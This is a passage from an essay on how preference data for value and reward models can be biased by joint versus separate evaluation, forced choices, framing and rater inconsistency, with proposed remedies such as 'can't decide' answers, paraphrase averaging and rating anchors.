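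Collecting more answers doesn't remove this error either, and it grows with the size of the future, so the four tests don't show that joint evaluation is safer. The case for joint evaluation depends on what people are judging. Distinction bias affects judgments of how an outcome will feel, so separate evaluation is riskier when futures differ in the number of people helped or harmed. Joint evaluation could be riskier when they differ in how pleasant a typical life would be.

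Who does the rating also matters. In the tests by Tripathi and colleagues, style swayed AI judges far more often in comparisons than in separate scoring. The researchers suggest that comparison amplifies subtle, often unimportant differences, such as tone. A developer who uses AI judges to compare futures might therefore need to rank wording first among these effects. Nobody has shown that human raters of futures behave this way, and the employers in Bohnet's study relied more on relevant scores when they compared candidates.

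A more basic objection is that comparisons may not be able to express some priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies how a system learns what decision rule a person wants by asking about one case at a time. Some priorities apply to the whole rule. For example, if a person wants benefits to be spread equally, their answer in one case depends on what happens in all the others.

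Suppose a rule gives out two treatments, each to either Ann or Ben. An egalitarian wants them to have one each, and so would give the first treatment to Ben if Ann is getting the second, and to Ann if Ben is. If a question about the first treatment doesn't mention the second, these two considerations cancel out and the egalitarian has no preference, so no number of such questions will reveal that the person cares about equality.

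Now suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and helping relatives a weight of 0.1, and Ann is a relative. The answers will consistently favour Ann, so the system will treat family as all that matters and give her both treatments. By the person's own weights, that outcome is worth 0.1, while giving each person one treatment is worth 0.95. A different learning method is unlikely to avoid this error, because it follows from the question.

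The objection is less serious for a value model that judges whole futures. A description of a future can include who receives what, so raters can take into account that one future is more equal than another. But long futures don't fit into short descriptions. If developers ask people to rate single policies or decades and then add up the scores, the total will leave out every priority that concerns the future as a whole, including equality between generations.

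Even a complete description of a future ends at some point, and raters may imagine what happens next. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished sequence by imagining how it will continue and what could have happened instead. They report that training language models on this assumption improves performance on mathematics and human preference data. This is only indirect evidence about how people think, but imagining the continuation could help explain why a rater might prefer a poor society that is improving to a richer one in decline.

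### Questions that people can't answer

Most comparisons force people to choose one option. Flanigan and Si reviewed 20 interviews from earlier research in which people decided who should receive a kidney. In 18 of them, they found at least one sign of hesitation, such as an explicit statement of difficulty, a reversal or discomfort. Choices between a city and thousands of cures would probably be at least as hard.

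To measure the effect of forcing undecided people to answer, the study simulated people choosing between candidates with five numerical features, such as those of patients waiting for a kidney. When undecided, a simulated person tossed a coin, followed their top priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learning system treated every answer as an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice. The table gives the loss from following the learned weights, as a share of the difference between the best and worst available choices.

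| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured the candidate most like them | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small enough to ignore. The worst cases matter more when a value model guides an optimiser, because the optimiser searches for extreme futures rather than sampling at random, and a small error in a weight can have large consequences in those futures. A developer who tests the model only on typical futures could easily miss this.

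Letting the simulated people say they were undecided made the system's estimates of the weights much more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, its total error was below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. A system that received only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as it assumed. Throwing away the undecided answers was worse still, with an error of 0.34.

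An undecided answer shows that the competing considerations are nearly balanced, which tightly limits the weights they could have. Having people also say whether they were undecided because they cared about both options or about neither made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button would provide most of the benefit.

These results come from simulations, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid thinking. The system also chose its own questions, and the gains could be smaller with a fixed list of questions.

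### What can developers do about it?

Giving raters the range of each quantity, as Hsee did for the CD changers, is the obvious remedy for separate evaluation, but the result depends on the range chosen. 800,000 cures look excellent if the range ends at one million but negligible if it ends at one billion. The ratings would also give little guidance about futures beyond the range. Range information therefore helps more with the reversal between J and S than with the problem of scale.

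To reduce framing effects, developers can write several versions of each description and assign them to raters at random. They should also write several versions for the trained model to score and use the average, so that an optimiser can choose among futures but can't raise a future's score by changing its wording.

Training reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases can also help. *reWordBench* found that this protected the models against other kinds of alteration as well. When the models were used to improve a language model's output, the results won up to 59% of comparisons with those from a standard reward model. The method needs paraphrases that are equivalent in meaning, because a model trained to ignore the difference between "200 saved" and "at least 200 saved" would learn to ignore a factual difference.

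Combining ratings and choices is more promising than using either alone, though it matters how they are combined. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings of three types, with five experts for each type. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities, and also compared the paintings in pairs. Because the same people judged the same paintings both ways, differences between raters can't explain the results.

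Comparisons produced more agreement among the experts than ratings did. On a scale from 0 (no agreement among the experts' rankings) to 1 (perfect agreement), comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings scored 0.697. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

To put the results of the comparisons on the 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues took paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used them as anchors. If q is a painting's score from the comparisons, its final score is

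1 + 4σ(aq + b)

where the researchers choose a and b to make the anchors' final scores match their ratings as closely as possible. With anchors, two different ways of calculating q gave final scores that differed by 0.157 points on average. Without them, the difference was 0.282.

Experts can agree and still be wrong because they share a bias, so choosing anchors by agreement could distort a model of futures. Raters who judge futures separately will agree most about those with an obvious feature, such as a lost city, and these are also the futures for which they are most likely to neglect the numbers. Developers who picked anchors by agreement would then build that neglect into the scale. They could avoid some of this by choosing anchors that people rate similarly whether they see them alone or beside others.

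Pooling the two kinds of data isn't enough. Suppose half of the data come from separate evaluation, with a weight of 0.25 on cures, and half from joint evaluation, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.625, just under two thirds, so S still beats J, by 0.125 to 0.1. Developers need to record how people saw each future and estimate the weights separately for each kind of evaluation.

If they haven't kept such records, they may still be able to detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of possible scores for each chatbot reply instead of a single score. They used judgments of helpfulness, judgments of harmlessness, and a mix of the two, without telling the models which judgments in the mix were which. In one version, the text of the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted scores with the helpfulness data and 77% with the harmlessness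 data, but only 53% with the mix. The drop suggests that an unrecorded factor was affecting the raters' judgments.

They also had the models judge replies by the low end of the range of scores. In one version, this reduced how often a model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one from 32% to 13%, without making it less accurate at judging helpfulness. The same rule would backfire with J and S. J scores −0.2 or 0.4 and S scores 0.05 or 0.2, depending on how people saw them, so a model that used the lower score would choose S. Developers can learn from a wide range of scores that the method of asking matters, but not which method to trust. If all the data came from separate evaluation, they wouldn't see that the method mattered.

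Repeated items have a similar limitation. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend exact repeats to detect answers with no opinion behind them, reworded items for preferences that depend on framing, and random orders for careless answering. But a rater who always gives cures a quarter of the proper weight will pass the exact-repeat test. To catch this mistake, developers need to show the future again, either with a different number of cures or beside another future.

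Developers also can't avoid the problem by recruiting better raters. In the data Ghafouri and colleagues studied, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent raters. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve the trained model.

Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, then using the comparisons to estimate how much each priority matters. A rater might say that each cure should count equally however many there are. Developers could then require the model's score to rise in proportion to the number of cures, which would stop the error from growing with scale, as the bird survey suggests it otherwise would. They would still have to estimate the value of a single cure, and could get it wrong if they relied on separate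 ratings. They would also have to decide what to do when a person endorses the principle but rejects the futures it ranks highest.
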